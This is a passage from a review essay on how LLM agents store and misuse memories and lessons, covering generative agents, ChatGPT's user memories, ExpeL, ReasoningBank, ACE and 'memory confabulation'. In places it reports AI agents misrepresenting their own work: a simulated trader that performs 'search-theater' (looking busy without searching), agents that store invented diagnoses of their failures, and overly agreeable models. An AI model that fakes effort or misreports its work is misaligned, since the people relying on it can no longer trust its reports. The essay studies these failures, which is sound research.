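Characters rarely invented whole events, but they added details to real ones. Isabella knew that Sam was a candidate, but she also told the interviewer that he would make an announcement the next day, which she and Sam had never discussed. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*, a book by an 18th-century economist of the same name. Retrieval could also be incomplete. Tom was sure that he would discuss the election with Isabella at the party but unsure whether there was a party, because he had retrieved the memory of their plan but not of the invitation.

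The model made these mistakes while it answered questions, so the characters' stored beliefs may have been correct. But the characters' conversations with each other also enter their memory streams. If Isabella had told a neighbour about the announcement, his next reflection could have cited the conversation accurately and still been wrong about Sam.

Isabella also formed a mistaken picture of herself. While she planned the party, other characters suggested a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. The ideas had little to do with her interests, but she rarely said no. When the interviewer later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues conclude that the interests of others had shaped her own. They suspect the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and may also make it too agreeable.

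Her answer could also have been politeness, since the question invited a yes. Interviewing a copy of Isabella who had never heard the suggestions would help distinguish the two explanations. Klaus's interview, printed in the paper's appendix, is harder to attribute to politeness because the question was open-ended. Asked what inspired him most, he named his research and creative writing, but also local politics, medication development, mathematical patterns in nature and a neighbour's art project. Several of these are other townspeople's interests. John works at the pharmacy and likes to discuss politics, and Wolfgang composes mathematical music. Yet when the interviewer had asked about his interests earlier, Klaus mentioned only writing and research. His self-description seems to have depended on which memories the question brought up.

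Newer research suggests that agreeable models are part of the cause. According to *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), language models change their answers more easily than humans do when they see other people's opinions. These models kept no memory between rounds, so the tendency doesn't depend on reflection. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), six models predicted how 391 people in the UK would change their views after reading Reddit comments. When the models knew a person's real starting position, five of the six showed no systematic lean in either direction, though some models made much larger errors about individuals than others. Models may therefore do better when they know where someone started than when they have to guess, but the lean is an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel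 out.

### Do simulated characters need accurate beliefs?

A defender of the design could reply that a game character needs only plausible beliefs. Park and colleagues set out to make believable characters, as animators do, and real people often misjudge themselves. A Klaus who thinks he is dedicated when he mostly fears a bad grade might even be more lifelike than one with perfect self-knowledge. This seems right for Smallville, as long as the characters are right about shared facts. Tom's doubts about the party are unconvincing because somebody had told him about it.

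The defence doesn't cover everything that Park and colleagues want to use such agents for. They imagine an agent that models a real person, makes her coffee on time and adjusts the lights to her mood, and they warn that a wrong inference about a user's goals could be annoying or harmful. They also propose using simulated people to test social theories. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) accepts plausibility as a practical standard for interactive software but not for science, because a simulation that only looks right may fail once conditions change. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) similarly objects that researchers often point to believable agents to justify exploring situations that nobody has observed, where it matters more whether the agents reach their behaviour in a realistic way.

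Many researchers have nevertheless kept the easier standard. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review of 35 papers, found that 15 relied entirely on subjective judgements of this kind. In the worst cases, researchers asked a language model to rate its own believability.

Accuracy matters even more for agents that do practical work. A coding agent that stores a plausible but false belief about a project may write faulty code. Yet according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, systems that learn by reflection save their conclusions based on the agent's own judgement, without separately checking that they are true.

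### Beliefs about real users

Chatbots now store beliefs about real people, and these beliefs can be compared with what those people wrote. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about users who donated their chat histories. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without an explicit request. About half contained psychological information, such as a user's wishes, plans or fears.

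Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, rate how well each user's history supported each memory. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. On a sample of 50, two researchers agreed with the model 93.7% of the time. Some low ratings were probably unfair, because the model didn't have access to files that users had uploaded. Other ratings may have been too high, because the history included ChatGPT's earlier memories, so a mistaken memory could count as support for a later copy of itself. That probably didn't happen often, since the average rating was 4.25 out of 5 with the full history and 4.11 with only the user's messages from the same conversation.

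One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." GPT-4o called this weakly supported. The user might have been making a playlist for a friend, or researching the 1990s. Still, most people who ask for bands like Nirvana presumably like Nirvana, so the memory is probably true. Unlike in Klaus's case, the request favours one explanation over its rivals, even if it doesn't prove it. The ratings measure whether the conversation supports a memory, and someone would have to ask the user to find out whether it's true.

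*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes an interface that would make this easier. It separates the facts a system finds in a user's messages from the conclusions it draws from those facts, and shows which messages led to each conclusion. If Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, a model may infer something about her health, her job and her manager, although she has mentioned none of them. By checking the source messages, she can see where the system went beyond what she wrote.

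### Agents that rewrite their self-descriptions

An agent's beliefs about itself are harder to check. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a desert where water is scarce. It gives each of 25 characters a profile with values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. As in Smallville, a character reflects when the importance of its new memories reaches a threshold. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then receives the original profile, the current one and some important memories, and may rewrite the current profile.

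Across nine runs, the characters added 111 moral boundaries, and 27 concerned self-deception, more than any other theme. Sela, a teacher, resolved not to lie to herself by calling her fear caution. Hale, a self-interested water trader, revised his profile five times in one run without completing a trade. He coined "search-theater" for looking busy without searching, and finally described himself as "capable of self-deception".

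Ng and colleagues warn that a revised boundary is not evidence of self-knowledge, although this one reads like hard-won insight. The prompt shows the model two versions of a character and asks whether the character has changed, which may suggest that it should have. The model's training may also favour such confessions. Hale's story is also unusual, since he died in six of the nine runs before reflecting at all. The simulation logs every action, so researchers could compare a confession with what the character did, and Ng and colleagues recommend such work.

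Three shorter runs used different thresholds. Five of the 25 characters revised their profiles at 40 points, two at 80, and only one at 150, the value used in Smallville. How often an agent revises its view of itself therefore depends partly on the threshold the developer picks.

Agents can describe themselves accurately when the software tracks the relevant facts, though nobody keeps figures for dedication or self-deception. In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026), reflection adjusts numerical settings that govern an agent's behaviour. When the agents described themselves, they cited correct figures for how they differed from others and how they had changed.

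*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) found that agents' descriptions of themselves became less similar to their initial descriptions over repeated rounds. Restoring the original text may not fully reverse such changes. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) changed an agent's self-description from careful to decisive and let it store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. He then restored the old description but left the memories in place. The agent's decisiveness score had risen from 2.0 to 7.0 after the change, and it fell only to 5.4 after the old description was restored, so about two thirds of the shift remained.

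The experiment used only five test tasks, with a language model as the judge. It also had no control agent that kept the careful description throughout while storing the same users' preferences. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the agent stayed decisive because it had come to see itself that way or because it remembered that its users liked quick answers.

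## Lessons carried from one task to others

A Reflexion agent's note that the lamp is on desk 1 helps it retry the same task, but the note is useless or misleading in another house. Researchers soon had agents write rules for new tasks. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compares its agent to a student who works through practice problems, retrying as needed, and then gets one attempt at each exam question.

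A wrong rule does more harm than a wrong note. A Reflexion agent uses its note on the next attempt at the same task, so a bad note can waste at most that task's remaining retries. A rule for new tasks stays in memory long after the task that prompted it. If it lowers the agent's chance of success by two percentage points on each of the next 800 tasks, the agent fails about 16 tasks it would otherwise have solved. The agent is unlikely to trace these failures to the rule, because each has other plausible causes and nobody repeats the task without the rule. The benefit of a good rule adds up in the same way.

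### The case for keeping lessons

Agents can save solutions that are hard to find but easy to reuse. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one answer is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 100 of these puzzles and let it keep notes, the "cheatsheet", from one puzzle to the next. Early on, the model wrote a Python program that searches through the possible combinations, saved it and reused it on later puzzles. It solved 99% of the set, compared with 19% when it had the same instructions and could run code but started each puzzle with an empty cheatsheet.

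GPT-4o solved only 6% of the puzzles when the software showed it the most similar past puzzles with its own answers, perhaps because most of those answers were wrong. The program is close to an ideal lesson, since it works on every puzzle of this kind and the model can check each result by doing the arithmetic. But a model has to find such a lesson before it can store it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept calculating by hand. It solved 14% of the puzzles with a cheatsheet and 10% without.

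Zhao and colleagues point out that people can read the rules an agent stores as text and delete the harmful ones, which is much harder when the knowledge is in a model's weights. Storing lessons as text also works with commercial models whose weights are secret.

### Rules by vote and routines from successes

ExpeL writes its rules after a practice phase. The agent attempts a set of training tasks, retrying its failures as in Reflexion, and the software records every attempt. GPT-4 then reads the current list of rules together with either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task or a batch of successes at different tasks. It can add a rule, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new rule starts with a count of 2. Each upvote or edit adds 1, each downvote subtracts 1, and the software deletes any rule that reaches zero. During testing, the agent reads the whole list, plus records of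 its successes at the training tasks most similar to the current one.

Zhao and colleagues added the counts because even a successful attempt can be clumsy and suggest a bad rule. A rule that GPT-4 derived from one odd record may lose its votes when the model reads others. But the count measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a rule while reading records, and ExpeL never tests a particular rule's effect by running the agent with and without it. The instructions also forbid mentioning the attempts behind a rule, which keeps the rule general but makes it harder to trace to its evidence if it seems doubtful.

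One of ExpeL's rules for ALFWorld, a simulated household, was that when searching for an item, the agent should "consider its nature and its typical usage". The agent had previously run out of time looking for a pan in drawers, on countertops and in cabinets, but once it had the rules, it went straight to the stove burners and found the pan there. Unlike the note about desk 1, this advice applies in any kitchen. The agent could also consult records of earlier successes, so the rule may not fully explain the improvement.

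With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the acting model, ExpeL raised success on ALFWorld from 40% to 59%, and on the Wikipedia questions of HotpotQA from 28% to 39%. Each part of the store helped on its own. With only the rules, the agent scored 50% on ALFWorld and 36% on HotpotQA, and with only the past records, it scored 55% and 31%. The rules also helped with a different task, fact-checking. After GPT-4 adapted the HotpotQA rules to it, the agent judged 70% of claims correctly, up from 63%.

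When GPT-4 also read the reflections that the agent had written between retries, the HotpotQA score fell from 39% to 29%, about the same as with no lessons. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of the reflections contained invented explanations, which misled GPT-4 when it wrote the rules.

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, store routines instead of advice. After each task on a website, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. If the verdict is yes, the model extracts a short sequence of steps that other tasks might need, and replaces details such as "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product. One early routine was "find a place by its name". The agent later extended it into a routine for getting a place's zip code. After a failure the agent writes nothing, so it can't record what to avoid. (If people have already supplied worked examples, the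 model can write all the routines in advance.)

The main test was WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on websites including a shop, a forum and a map. Using GPT-4 and routines that a model had put into general terms, the agent completed 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that worked without human-written routines. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that used simple code instead of a language model to collect the steps of successful attempts and remove duplicates and invalid actions. It completed 35.6%. On a second set of web tasks, the model's routines did slightly better than the records collected by code.

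### Learning from failures without an answer key

In Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model learns while it works, without a separate practice phase or access to correct answers. After each question, it judges its own answer and rewrites the cheatsheet, keeping what seems useful and removing what seems wrong. In a second version, the software retrieves the three most similar earlier questions and the model's answers to them, and the model uses these to update the cheatsheet before answering the new question.

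*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses separate instructions for writing lessons from successes and failures. When a task ends, the agent's model labels the attempt a success or a failure without seeing the correct answer. It must then work out why a supposed success worked, or what went wrong in a supposed failure and how to prevent it. It writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and one to three sentences of advice. The software adds these to the store without merging or revising anything. Before a new task, it retrieves the lessons from the most similar past tasks.

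This design makes the verdict more important than it was in Agent Workflow Memory. If the model mistakes a failure for a success, it explains a success that never happened and stores the explanation as a strategy. The instruction for failures also assumes that each failure has a preventable cause. Nakayashiki (2026) tested this assumption in *Lessons from Luck*, using failures that were due to chance.

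### Adding entries instead of rewriting the whole text

Dynamic Cheatsheet relies on the model to reproduce everything worth keeping each time it updates its notes, so one bad update can erase useful lessons. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran it on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 updates, the cheatsheet held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model cut the text to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no cheatsheet.

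Zhang and colleagues call this "context collapse". They describe a single episode, so their report doesn't show how often such collapses happen. Suzgun and colleagues had already seen a milder form, in which the model sometimes wrote a remark such as "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of copying the content.

Zhang and colleagues' own design, ACE, avoids rewriting the whole memory. One copy of the model attempts the task, another draws lessons from the record, and a third turns them into short entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to a numbered list, so the model never has to reproduce the old ones, and removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. Each entry has two counters for how often the model marked it as helpful or harmful while attempting a task. These counts are better evidence than ExpeL's votes because they come from using the entry. They still reflect the model's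 opinion, though, since it doesn't know how the attempt would have gone without the entry.

Researchers disagree about how long the store should be. Zhang and colleagues argue that models do best with long, detailed notes and can pick out the relevant parts. Sheverev and colleagues think that compressing memory often matters more than accumulating it. The best length may depend on the task. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a successor to ACE that revises both the contents of the store and its method of building it. Its stores ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens across tasks, and it needed 4.8 times fewer practice attempts than ACE.

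### How large the reported gains are

The table compares each agent with the same model working without stored lessons. A self-grade is a model's judgment of its own attempt, made without access to the correct answer. For Dynamic Cheatsheet, the table shows the better of the two versions, which slightly favors it in the comparison. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students.

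| Design and model | Test | Without lessons | With lessons | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, GPT-4o | Game of 24 | 19.0% | 99.0% | Self-grade |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 50.0% | Self-grade |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, GPT-4o | AIME 2020–2024 | 24.1% | 24.8% | Self-grade |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, GPT-4o | Engineering questions | 51.6% | 51.2% | Self-grade |
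| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash | WebArena, without the map | 40.5% | 48.8% | Self-grade |
| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Pro | WebArena, without the map | 46.7% | 53.9% | Self-grade |
| ReasoningBank, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena, without the map | 41.7% | 46.3% | Self-grade |
| ACE, DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld | 42.4% | up to 59.5% | Results of running its code |

The measured benefit of stored lessons depends heavily on the baseline. Suzgun and colleagues report that Claude's AIME 2024 score more than doubled, from 23.3% to 50.0%. The lower score comes from a plain prompt without their instructions for solving problems and running code. Those instructions alone raised the score to 36.7%, so the stored lessons account for only about half of the improvement, or four questions on a 30-question exam.

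ReasoningBank's results are more consistent. It beat Agent Workflow Memory with all three models, and agents using it also needed fewer steps per task. When Ouyang and colleagues had the agent attempt each task five times and compare the attempts before writing its lessons, the success rate rose by another 2 to 3 points.

Lessons may also help less as text than when they are trained into a model's weights. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, tested Qwen3.6-27B on the 165 questions of GAIA, which require web searches and other tools. The model answered 38.8% correctly at first. After each failure it wrote a lesson, and the software trained the lesson into a small set of additional weights before a retry. This raised the score to 55.8%, 10.3 points higher than when the model read its reflections as text. Collecting the reflections in a shared file,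 Skills.md, also worked less well than training them into weights. Most of the experiment involved retrying the same questions, but in a separate test, training on lessons from easier GAIA questions improved success on harder, unseen ones by 10.5 points.

### Repeating the runs and shuffling the tasks

Researchers usually run an agent through a set of web tasks once, in a fixed order. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank by running each three times in the usual order and three times in each of two shuffled orders. They used GPT-5 mini and gave it the official result of each task, so that mistakes in grading its own work would not affect the lessons.

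| | WebArena | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 54.8% | 54.9% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, usual order | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, shuffled orders | 49.1%, 49.8% | 52.4%, 52.9% |
| ReasoningBank, usual order | 56.3% | 55.6% |
| ReasoningBank, shuffled orders | 49.8%, 50.7% | 56.0%, 56.4% |

The best result on WebArena is a gain of 1.5 points, which isn't statistically significant. Three further runs gave about the same gain, which also wasn't significant. The agents did worse with lessons than without them in both shuffled orders.

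Ye and colleagues think that the usual order helps because it starts with easy tasks. Without lessons, the agent solves about 75% of the first WebArena tasks but fewer than 40% after task 150. An agent that begins with easy tasks can fill its memory with lessons from successes, but real users send requests in any order. This explanation fits WebArena better than VisualWebArena, a similar set of tasks that also involve images, where ReasoningBank did slightly better in the shuffled orders. The comparison also depends on an agent without memory scoring the same in any order, which it should as long as each website returns to its original state before the next task.

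A stronger model may have less to gain from lessons. GPT-5 mini with no lessons did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro had done with ReasoningBank in the original paper. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Ye and colleagues also found a smaller gain with Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. Its score rose from 49.0% to 51.0% in the usual order and fell to 48.0% in a shuffled order, while Ouyang and colleagues had reported a gain of 7.2 points. The two teams used different agent software, and Ye and colleagues included the map tasks, so this isn't an exact replication.

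Results also varied between identical runs. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without lessons and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Lessons can widen such gaps because an early success or failure affects what the agent writes down, and so what it reads later. The gap grew in 17 of 24 comparisons with GPT-5 mini, but in only 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A full WebArena run with GPT-5 mini cost about $25, so reporting only one run is hard to justify.

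On SCUBA, a set of tasks in business software, the agent did best with a design that stored whole records of past attempts. It completed 33.2% of the tasks with that design, 31.1% with ReasoningBank, 28.0% with Agent Workflow Memory and 29.7% with nothing stored.

### A shortcut that spread

Ye and colleagues read some of the lessons to find out what had gone wrong. In one map task, the agent had to check whether a person could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. When the website's route planner failed to load, the agent took the coordinates from the page's URL, calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, and added about 30% for bends in the road. It correctly answered yes and saved the method as a "robust routing fallback".

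That advice is quite sensible when the route planner is broken, but the agent also used the formula in other map tasks, where the user did not want an estimate. The earlier a run stored the lesson, the more often the agent retrieved it. This may be one reason ReasoningBank lowered success on the map tasks from 53.2% to 48.6% with the tasks in their usual order.

Other lessons recommended actions that the agent could not take. Many suggested using an API, a channel through which programs exchange data directly, although the agent could only operate a browser. The model that wrote the lessons had no information about this restriction. Ye and colleagues rewrote its instructions to rule out such advice, and showed it the scoring criteria and which clicks had failed. In one shuffled order, these changes raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% that the agent reached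 without lessons.

### Memory files in commercial agents

Commercial coding agents keep many of their lessons in plain text files. Sheverev and colleagues trace this practice to MemGPT, a 2023 design in which the model itself decides what to write to its memory and when to look something up. They give CLAUDE.md, a file used with Claude Code, as an example.

Claude Code's index of notes works more like ExpeL's list of rules than like ReasoningBank, because the software loads the start of the index into every conversation, whatever the task. A general rule near the top, such as which command runs a project's tests, is therefore always available, but so is a mistaken one, even in work unrelated to the session that produced it. Retrieval by similarity limits this damage, but it can also miss a useful rule that Claude wrote during a very different task.

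Ye and colleagues tested a design of this type, built with Letta Code, a coding-agent framework from the makers of MemGPT. After each task, a separate agent was told the result, read the record of the task and edited a folder of files that included the main agent's instructions. The tasks were office work such as managing email and calendars. With the files, the success rate fell from 24.5% to 22.3% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and from 30.5% to 29.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. These small drops may be noise, but neither model improved overall.

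Nobody corrected the files between tasks in that experiment, whereas a Claude Code user can open the notes and delete a bad one. Ye and colleagues recommend building tools for this kind of review. A person who knew that the WebArena agent had only a browser could have removed the advice about APIs when it first appeared.

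## False diagnoses: when the agent misreads why it failed

A *false diagnosis* is a lesson that gives the wrong reason for a failure. It can sound as sensible as a correct one, so it is harder to spot than the WebArena agent's advice about APIs, which was clearly useless to anyone who knew the agent had only a browser. The Reflexion agent wrote a false diagnosis when it overlooked a desk lamp and then blamed the order of its search. Dixit and colleagues describe worse cases, including an agent that wrote about the wrong task in 14 consecutive reflections.

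To diagnose a failure, an agent has to know that it failed, find the step that went wrong, and work out why. In Reflexion, the Evaluator judges whether the agent failed, and the model has to do the other two steps.

### Can a model find its own mistakes?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again without any hint about whether the first answer was right. They call this intrinsic self-correction. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer may push it towards one of them.

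Huang and colleagues attribute the gains reported in earlier studies, including Reflexion, to software that used the correct answers to decide when the agent should stop. An agent that stops as soon as it is right cannot replace a right answer with a wrong one. When GPT-3.5 was stopped this way, its accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, though each rejected answer also left it fewer options to guess from. The criticism applies to Reflexion's HotpotQA results but not to its programming results, for which the agent wrote its own tests.

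A month later, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested finding a mistake separately from fixing it. Models generally struggled to find the mistake in a chain of reasoning, even in clear-cut cases. When the researchers told them where it was, their results improved on all five reasoning tasks. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still had trouble finding errors, even when given the correct solution.

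Some later research has been more encouraging. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them as they continued. Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, though, because the model might never have made them on its own. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the benefit depends on the task, for example on whether the model can check its answer against explicit constraints.

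A better model won't necessarily correct itself more often. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Li (2026), who found that weaker models fix a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones, because the errors that strong models still make are deeper. Training has had mixed results. *First Try Matters* (2025) trained models on more examples in which reflection turns a wrong answer into a right one, but this didn't make them better at correcting their answers. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) had more success by prompting models to reflect in more depth when answering. This fixed 69.3% of the cases in which they had previously failed to correct themselves, although a few of these would probably have been fixed on any retry.

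These studies mostly concern an answer that the model has just written. An agent's record is usually longer and includes many replies from the environment. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 1,821 recorded attempts at six kinds of task, including ALFWorld. Two language models labelled the failures in each attempt, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the most serious failures. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, both from 2025, then had to identify whether, where and why an attempt had gone wrong.

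Both models got the first question right about 94% of the time, but that is weak evidence of skill because the researchers had mostly selected attempts that contained failures. Fewer than 30% of the attempts passed all three stages. Knowing where the errors were helped less than in the 2023 experiment. Even when the researchers pointed out the steps that had gone wrong, GPT-4.1 named the correct type of failure only 56% of the time, and Qwen3-32B 45%. A judge model gave their one-sentence explanations higher average scores, 0.75 and 0.60 out of 1, so some of the errors may have come from choosing between similar categories.

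BenchTrace also tested whether agents that had seen a failure avoided a similar one later. Only fully correct reflections were strongly associated with avoiding it. This correlation may exist because some failures are easier both to diagnose and to avoid. Still, it suggests that the diagnosis itself matters, which the experiments with generic advice to robot-arm programs had put in doubt.

### Memory confabulation

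Dixit and colleagues use the term *memory confabulation* for a false diagnosis that lasts. The agent writes a mistaken account of its task or failure, stores it, acts on it in the next attempt, and repeats it in later reflections, even though the software presents the correct task at the start of every attempt. They distinguish this from hallucination, which they treat as an error in a single output.

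The word "confabulation" comes from medicine, where the reference work StatPearls defines it as a disorder in which a patient produces a false memory without meaning to deceive. Doctors sometimes call it "honest lying", which is also the paper's title. The neurologist Armin Schnider told the neurology magazine Brain & Life that many patients aren't aware of doing it. According to Scientific American's *Is Your Brain Lying to You?*, patients often build the false memory from pieces of real ones, and contradicting them may prolong the confabulation as they try to explain their account.

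In both cases, an invented account replaces an observed one. But one theory holds that patients confabulate to fill gaps in their memory, and a Reflexion agent has no such gap, because the model that writes the reflection has the log of the whole attempt in its context window. The comparison also doesn't require that a language model sincerely believes anything, since the researchers study only what it writes and what it does next.

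Reading every reflection and judging its truth would take a long time, so Dixit and colleagues count a reflection as confabulated if it doesn't mention the object the task is about. If the task is to cool a mug, a reflection without the word "mug" counts as confabulated.

This rule is a rough proxy for a false belief. "I should have stood beside the lamp before using it" correctly diagnoses a failure to examine a letter, but the rule counts it as confabulated because it leaves out the letter. The rule can also miss a false diagnosis. In the mug and desk lamp example, the reflection that wrongly blamed the search order passes because it names the mug. The paper acknowledges that an agent can name the right object and still misdiagnose the failure.

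### The Reflection Repetition Rate

To find agents that were stuck on one account, Dixit and colleagues measured how often their reflections repeated themselves. For a memory M that holds the reflections r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the Reflection Repetition Rate is

$$\text{RRR} = \frac{\left|\{\, r_i : i \ge 1,\ \exists\, j < i,\ \text{sim}(r_i, r_j) \ge 0.85 \,\}\right|}{|M| - 1}$$

The numerator counts the reflections that closely match any earlier one. The denominator counts all reflections except the first, which has no earlier one to match. The similarity *sim* compares the two texts character by character and ranges from 0 to 1.

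Suppose an agent writes five reflections about a lamp: "The lamp is broken", "The lamp is unplugged", "The lamp is broken", "The command is wrong" and "The lamp is unplugged". Two of the four reflections after the first repeat earlier ones, so the rate is 2/4 = 0.5. The paper calls a memory "frozen" when this rate is 0.5 or higher.

The rate doesn't measure whether the reflections are true. An agent may correctly conclude that it must stand beside the lamp, keep failing because it can't find the lamp, and score 1 for repeating the same true sentence. An agent that rewords the same false diagnosis each time scores 0.

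Shinn and colleagues published logs of up to 15 attempts at each of ALFWorld's 134 household tasks. The agent failed and reflected at least once in 50 of these tasks, and in 16 of those 50 its memory was frozen. None of the 121 reflections written for those 16 tasks named the right object. In one task the agent had to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. In some other tasks the agent kept the right destination and got only the object wrong.

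The tasks with frozen memories took an average of 7.6 attempts, compared with 1.5 for the rest, and the rank correlation between repetition and the number of attempts was 0.81. Some of that correlation is built into the measure. An agent that succeeds after one reflection has had no chance to repeat itself, and the formula divides zero by zero. With an average of 1.5 attempts, about half or more of the other 34 tasks must have had only one reflection. Each further failure adds a reflection, which has more earlier ones to match. Hard tasks would therefore tend to produce high repetition rates even if repetition did no harm.

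### What happened when the researchers wiped the memory

Removing the reflections is a better way to test whether they did harm. Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again with GPT-3.5 Turbo, wiping the agent's memory before each of up to ten attempts. They also tried several other ways of writing reflections.

| Setup | Tasks solved, out of 16 | Reflections that name the object | Average repetition rate |
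|---|---|---|---|
| Published Reflexion logs | Unclear | 0 of 121 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no memory | 2 | No reflections | No reflections |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, must quote the failed step | 2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, software lists the failed commands | 3 | 134 of 156 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary Reflexion | 2 | 142 of 142 | 0.53 |

Without memory, the agent solved two tasks on the first attempt. In the original logs, these tasks had taken 7 and 8 attempts. Both involved examining an object under a lamp. The paper calls them "memory-harmful" and takes them as evidence that the stored reflections caused the earlier failures. It calls the other 14 tasks "task-hard" because the agent failed them even without misleading reflections.

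Both labels depend on what happened in the original runs, and the paper contradicts itself about that. Its results table lists a number for each task, which the caption describes as the attempts needed to solve it. Twelve of the 16 numbers are 10 or lower, which would mean the agent solved those tasks within ten attempts. But the column's bottom row reports no tasks solved, and the text also says the agent solved none within ten attempts. Every number has a dagger beside it that might explain this, but the paper never defines it. The numbers add up to 121, the same as the number of reflections, so they probably count failed attempts.

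If the agent succeeded after those failures, as the caption implies, then it solved ten of the supposedly "task-hard" tasks within ten attempts with its memory and failed them without it. In that case, either the reflections were useful despite naming the wrong object, or something else changed between the runs. Shinn and colleagues' results support the caption's implication. They reported that Reflexion left only four of the 134 tasks unsolved, so if these logs come from the same run, the agent must have solved at least 12 of the 16.

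The language model may have changed as well. Dixit and colleagues say the original logs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Shinn and colleagues write that they used GPT-3 for ALFWorld. If Shinn and colleagues are right, the memory-wiping test compared two different models, and neither the two improvements nor the 14 failures can be attributed to memory alone.

It's also hard to see how an agent that wrote only about the wrong object could finish so many tasks. Perhaps it ignored its reflections and followed the task description. Or, since the researchers took the correct object from the name of each task's folder, some folders may have been matched to the wrong logs, which would make accurate reflections look like confabulations. That would help explain why the count is exactly zero, since even a confused agent might name the right object now and then. The paper doesn't include a log that would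 show which explanation is right.

Even without these problems, two tasks would be weak evidence of cause. The researchers chose the 16 tasks because their reflections repeated, which mostly happened in long runs of failures. Some of those runs were probably unlucky, so an agent starting fresh would often do better whether or not it kept its memory. A fair test would run the same model several times on each task, both with and without the memory. Bai and colleagues' ALFWorld results make it quite plausible that false reflections sometimes hurt performance, but the memory-wiping test doesn't establish how often.

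### Does more detailed feedback help?

Dixit and colleagues blame the false diagnoses on feedback that is only pass or fail. It doesn't show which step failed, so the model invents a plausible explanation. A failed software test, by contrast, shows which input produced the wrong result.

They support this by comparing the four kinds of task in the Reflexion logs. The share of frozen memories was 17% in HumanEval, where the agent sees test results, compared with 32% in ALFWorld and 82% in the online shop WebShop, which both give pass-or-fail feedback. But the HumanEval figure represents only 4 of 23 problems, and its difference from ALFWorld could easily be chance. The tasks also differ in many ways besides the feedback, since HumanEval involves writing short functions and ALFWorld involves searching a house.

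The paper's figures for HotpotQA don't belong in this comparison. It lists 46% of the questions as frozen, but these are the questions that the agent never answered correctly in seven attempts, whatever its reflections contained. The listed repetition rate, 0.059, is the share of wrong answers that the agent corrected from one attempt to the next. The paper then compares this 5.9% with "correction" rates of 64% for ALFWorld and 83% for WebShop, which are actually repetition rates. It makes the same mistake when it says that HumanEval agents correct themselves nearly ten times as often as HotpotQA agents.

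In 121 of the 218 WebShop reflections from frozen memories, the agent described a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, but didn't work out which size, colour or price limit it had overlooked. Such a reflection can be true but of little use on the next attempt.

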